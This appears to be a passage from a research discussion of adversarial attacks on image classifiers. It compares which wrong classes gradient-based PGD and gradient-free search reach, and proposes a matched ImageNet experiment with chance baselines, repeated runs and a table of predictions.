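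Comparing two attacks only on images that both fool removes the bias caused by their different success rates, but it also biases the results by excluding the harder images. Suppose a gradient attack fools all of 100 images and a gradient-free search fools only the 60 closest to a boundary. On those 60, both attacks end in a top-five class 80% of the time. On the other 40, the gradient attack does so 40% of the time. The gradient attack's overall rate is then 64%, compared with 80% for the search, even though their rates are the same on the images both fool.

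Such a selection can be very uneven. Chitic and colleagues began with 100 combinations of image and network for each combination of source and target class. Of the 437 pairs in their selection, only 4 turned a brown bear into "pirate", while 66 turned a mountain bike into "strainer".

Some models also have gradients that mislead the attacker, such as a very confident CIFAR-10 network on which PGD barely worked until Croce and Hein rescaled the logits. Other models contain steps that can't be differentiated. Gradient-free attacks still work on these models, but estimating a gradient makes no sense, according to Suya and colleagues. When the gradient is faulty, PGD's final class may depend mostly on that faulty gradient. A useful check is whether the gradient-free search succeeds on many images where a long PGD run with the same budget fails. The 716 and 549 successes in the study by Chitic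 and colleagues are not evidence of this problem, because BIM had only five steps and still reached the target every time.

### A matched experiment

A better experiment would use the same images and networks for every attack and change only whether the attack has gradients and when it stops. It could use 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all the networks classify correctly. The gradient-based attack would be PGD, and the gradient-free one would be a random search that keeps helpful changes. Both would start from the unchanged image, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

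Both attacks should continue past the first wrong label until their steps or queries run out, and the experimenter should record both that first label and the final one. Each run would then show the result of stopping at either point, and any difference between its two labels could come only from continuing the attack.

An experiment would need to run both attacks with both cross-entropy and the margin loss. After the label changes, optimizing the margin loss keeps raising the score of whichever wrong class scores highest, so the label would probably stay the same. An experiment that used only the margin loss would therefore tend to understate the effect of the stopping point.

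For each label, the experimenter would record its rank on the clean image, its WordNet group and the cosine between its weight vector and that of the source class. The simple chance rate for the top five is 0.4%, but a second chance rate should account for classes that many attacked images end in, such as "window screen". The experimenter could calculate it by randomly reassigning an attack's resulting classes among its images and counting the matches again.

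Each attack should also run several times with different random choices. If two runs of the same search agree on only 70% of images, 70% agreement between the search and PGD would not suggest that the two attacks differ. A test on too few images could also easily miss a difference of 5 percentage points. With a true top-five rate of 75%, the standard error is about 0.6 points for 5,000 images but 6 points for 50.

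The results would be easier to interpret with an added attack that estimates gradients from queries, like HopSkipJump, which would help to show whether the gradient's direction matters or only access to the weights. Merging near-identical classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" would also help. Brunner and colleagues note that an attack using only the model's decisions can work with any yes-or-no rule about its output, including one that treats all cat breeds as a single class. PGD's loss would have to use the same rule.

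The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | First wrong label | Label at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients lead to unrelated classes | PGD ends further from the source than the search | The gap remains or grows |
| Search without gradients stays close | The search ends in a close class more often than PGD | The search is still in a close class |
| The stopping point matters more | Both end in close classes about equally often | Both end further away, by similar amounts |
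| Similar classes attract both attacks | Both usually end in close classes | Both usually remain in close classes |

Either of the first two explanations could be true without the other. PGD might end in distant classes without the search ending in especially close ones, or both might end in close classes. Both attacks might also cross into a similar class first, with only PGD then moving on to distant ones. In that case, it would take both gradients and the stopping point to explain the difference.
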